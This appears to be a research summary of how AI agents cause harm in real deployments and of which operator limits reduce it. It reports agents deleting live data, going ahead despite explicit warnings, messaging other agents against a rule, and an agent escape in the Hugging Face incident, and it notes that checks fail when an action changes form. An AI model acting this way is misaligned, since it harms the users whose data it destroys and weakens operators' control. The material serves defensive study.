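All five models did more harm without an attacker than when they read untrusted instructions, though for DeepSeek the difference was only one percentage point. Similarly, of the 72 original incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The most common harm was lost data, and the most common causes were acting on the wrong target and taking a serious step that nobody had to confirm. An operator who tests only for attacks would miss most of these failures.

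Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but this figure includes older and weaker models and later changes to the replications. In the main runs, at least one of the five models did harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Newer models may do harm less often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of incident runs on 63 replications, compared with 15–35% for the other five models on the same set.

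Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%. Changing the environment is therefore likely to help more than changing the model. Running the whole set on one model cost between $0.54 and $47, so an operator could afford to repeat it with every new version.

### Removing the hazard or warning about it

In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues took, for each model, the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most often and changed one thing at a time. The ranges below cover the five models. The last row comes from the controls for the full set, so it is not exactly comparable to the other rows.

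| Change | Runs with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83–98% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17–60% |
| A warning stating the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| The hazard removed | 0–1% |

In the Replit case, the full warning was that the tests would delete the live database. With the full warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only one of 40 runs, but at least one other model still did harm in 62% of runs. Anyone who can write such a warning already knows about the hazard and can often remove it instead. Warnings are more useful when the hazard has to stay, such as when the agent's job is to change a live database.

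Repeating a rule did much less, probably because the agents rarely realised they were about to break it. Wang and colleagues had a model read 164 harmful runs by Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. In 64 of them, the hazard had appeared in a tool result before the harm, but the agent never wrote that it was a hazard. Some models also go ahead when the danger is clear. In 22 of 49 harmful DeepSeek runs, the model kept choosing the harmful step even when warned immediately before it.

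In a replication of the first stage of the Hugging Face incident, removing the hazard again worked better than a rule. Half of 70 agents had a task they couldn't finish, and a line in their settings listed a shared message board. Eleven of those 35 asked for help on it. When the line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted anything. In a larger run with the board and a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents with an impossible task posted anyway.

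Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports and from the vendors' repairs. The table adds up the runs of all five models. The last column shows a smaller set of replications in which the researchers kept the defence but changed the form of the harmful action.

| Defence | Runs with harm | After a change of form |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
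| Checks on tool calls, narrower credentials and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The second row combines strong limits with weak ones. The checks that failed when an action changed form were those that recognised it by its appearance, such as a list of forbidden paths. Checking the substance can work much better. In one incident, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Models did harm in 15 of 16 runs when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a fingerprint of the full description.

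The perfect score for confirmation is weak evidence about real approvers, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired. Most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through. Confirmation also made GPT-5.6-luna somewhat less useful. It finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence, although the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation. Data-flow tracking looks more promising, since GPT-5.6-luna finished 18 of 27 tasks with it. These groups contained different tasks, so the completion rates are only roughly comparable.

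### What an offline copy cannot show

A replication shows that a hazard can cause the reported harm, but it can't prove that the hazard did so in the original incident. Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' logs, and few reports include the model's version, its instructions or the conversation before the error. Twelve replications never reproduced the harm, but this doesn't show that the reports were wrong. Seven of the twelve involved deletions or cloud services, and their reports described the final command but little of what led up to it.

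Different builders can also get different results from the same incident. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the written records, harm occurred in about a third of runs in both versions. But the two versions agreed on whether the incident would repeat for only six of the 11.

The percentages are not failure rates for real products, because researchers chose situations that had already gone wrong once and most runs used a simplified harness. Researchers also ran ten replications in Codex and Claude Code with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all in one replication where the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals. These results are close to the simplified harness's results for the same models, which is reassuring, but they cover only one kind of task.

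Some hazards exist only in the real system. Wang and colleagues could not rebuild the Hugging Face agents' escape because it relied on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure. An operator's copy may similarly lack a hazard if it leaves out a forgotten token or an undocumented connection. The operator should list what the real credentials can reach before assuming the copy is complete.

### How the record of incidents is built

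Tests based on past incidents also depend on which incidents people report. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a catalogue of 487 records. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a working source and a supporting quotation. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

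Most of the records describe harm that could have happened but didn't. Security researchers contributed 285 of them, which are demonstrations or disclosures of flaws, and only five of those involved harm to anyone. The other 202 are attacks in real use or failures without an attacker, and 179 of those caused harm.

The overall share of cases that involved real harm depends mainly on who publishes them. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336, none with real harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

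The registry could also mislead someone choosing a limit. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This difference isn't strong evidence for approval, because 23 of the 25 approval records were researchers' demonstrations or disclosed flaws, which almost never involve harm. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the data can't show the effect of autonomy.

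In the registry, 34 of the 81 harmful cases (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% in Wang and colleagues' collection. Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues left out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and counted attack campaigns separately. Both collections show that agents do serious harm without an attacker, but the true proportion of such cases can't be determined from either.

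For someone setting limits, the largest gap is in the evidence about limits. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether any control worked, and too few sources describe the size of the loss or whether it could be reversed. Companies seldom publish an account of a limit that held. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in the subject.

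Individual reports can be wrong too. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. An operator can use these records to find hazards worth testing, but should estimate how often they occur from its own logs.

### Choosing a rule for each kind of action

With the test results, the operator can go through the list of everything the agent can reach and choose a rule for each action.

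| Action | Rule | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable and small | Allow it | Correcting a product description |
| Recoverable but large | Cap it and stage it | Editing thousands of order records |
| Irreversible but tolerable | Require confirmation | Paying an $800 refund |
| Irreversible and intolerable | Withhold the authority, or do not deploy | Publishing customers' card details |

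An action counts as recoverable only if the operator has reversed its effects in a test. Recovery often failed in the public reports, so the operator should treat an action with an untested undo button as irreversible. If the operator can only compensate for an error, it should count the cost of compensation as a loss.

Damage counts as small only if the total that could accumulate before someone stops the agent is small, so even allowed actions need a cap if the agent can repeat them quickly.

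Confirmation suits actions where a mistaken approval would hurt but not ruin anyone. The shop's $40 refunds may be as irreversible as its $800 ones, but the shop can avoid approval fatigue by letting the agent pay small refunds from a fixed daily budget and requiring confirmation only for larger ones.

If a loss would be intolerable, the operator should first remove any access the task doesn't need, such as the shop's card details. If the task requires the dangerous authority, a person should keep doing it. People make mistakes too, so this helps only if the person is less likely than the AI to make the mistake that causes the loss.

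### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 100 payment errors a year, each costing $50,000, so its operator loses $5 million a year. The operator can either train the agent to make half as many errors or cap each payment at $500.

The training saves $2.5 million. With the cap, the 100 errors cost $50,000 in total, so it saves $4.95 million, nearly twice as much.

Now suppose that one error in the hundred gets around the cap and costs $10 million, perhaps because the agent changes a supplier's bank details instead of making a payment. This error would have cost the same without the cap. If training halves the chance of every error, including this one, the average yearly losses are:

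| Choice | All errors stay within the cap | One in 100 escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5,000,000 | $14,950,000 |
| Half as many errors | $2,500,000 | $7,475,000 |
| $500 cap | $50,000 | $10,049,500 |
| Both | $25,000 | $5,024,750 |

The training is now the better choice, as it is whenever the escaping error costs more than about $4.85 million. An operator who looked only at the 99 ordinary errors would choose the cap and feel safe. Even both measures together leave a loss of about $5 million.

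The cap also blocks useful work. If it stops 10,000 legitimate payments a year, each worth $60 in profit, the operator loses $600,000, and the cap's benefit in the first case falls from $4.95 million to $4.35 million. If the blocked work were worth more than $2.45 million, training would be better even with no escapes, ignoring the cost of training. The operator could instead have employees handle the larger payments, which would cost $50,000 at $5 each and recover the $600,000.

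Testing can only partly reduce the uncertainty about escapes. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of an escape in a year with 100 errors is below 1%, the operator would need about 30,000 varied attempts without an escape.

It is usually easier to put the $10 million out of the agent's reach. The operator can keep only $100,000 in the account the agent uses and remove the agent's permission to change bank details. If an error that escaped these limits could injure someone or leak a medical record, the operator would have to prevent it or not give the agent the task.
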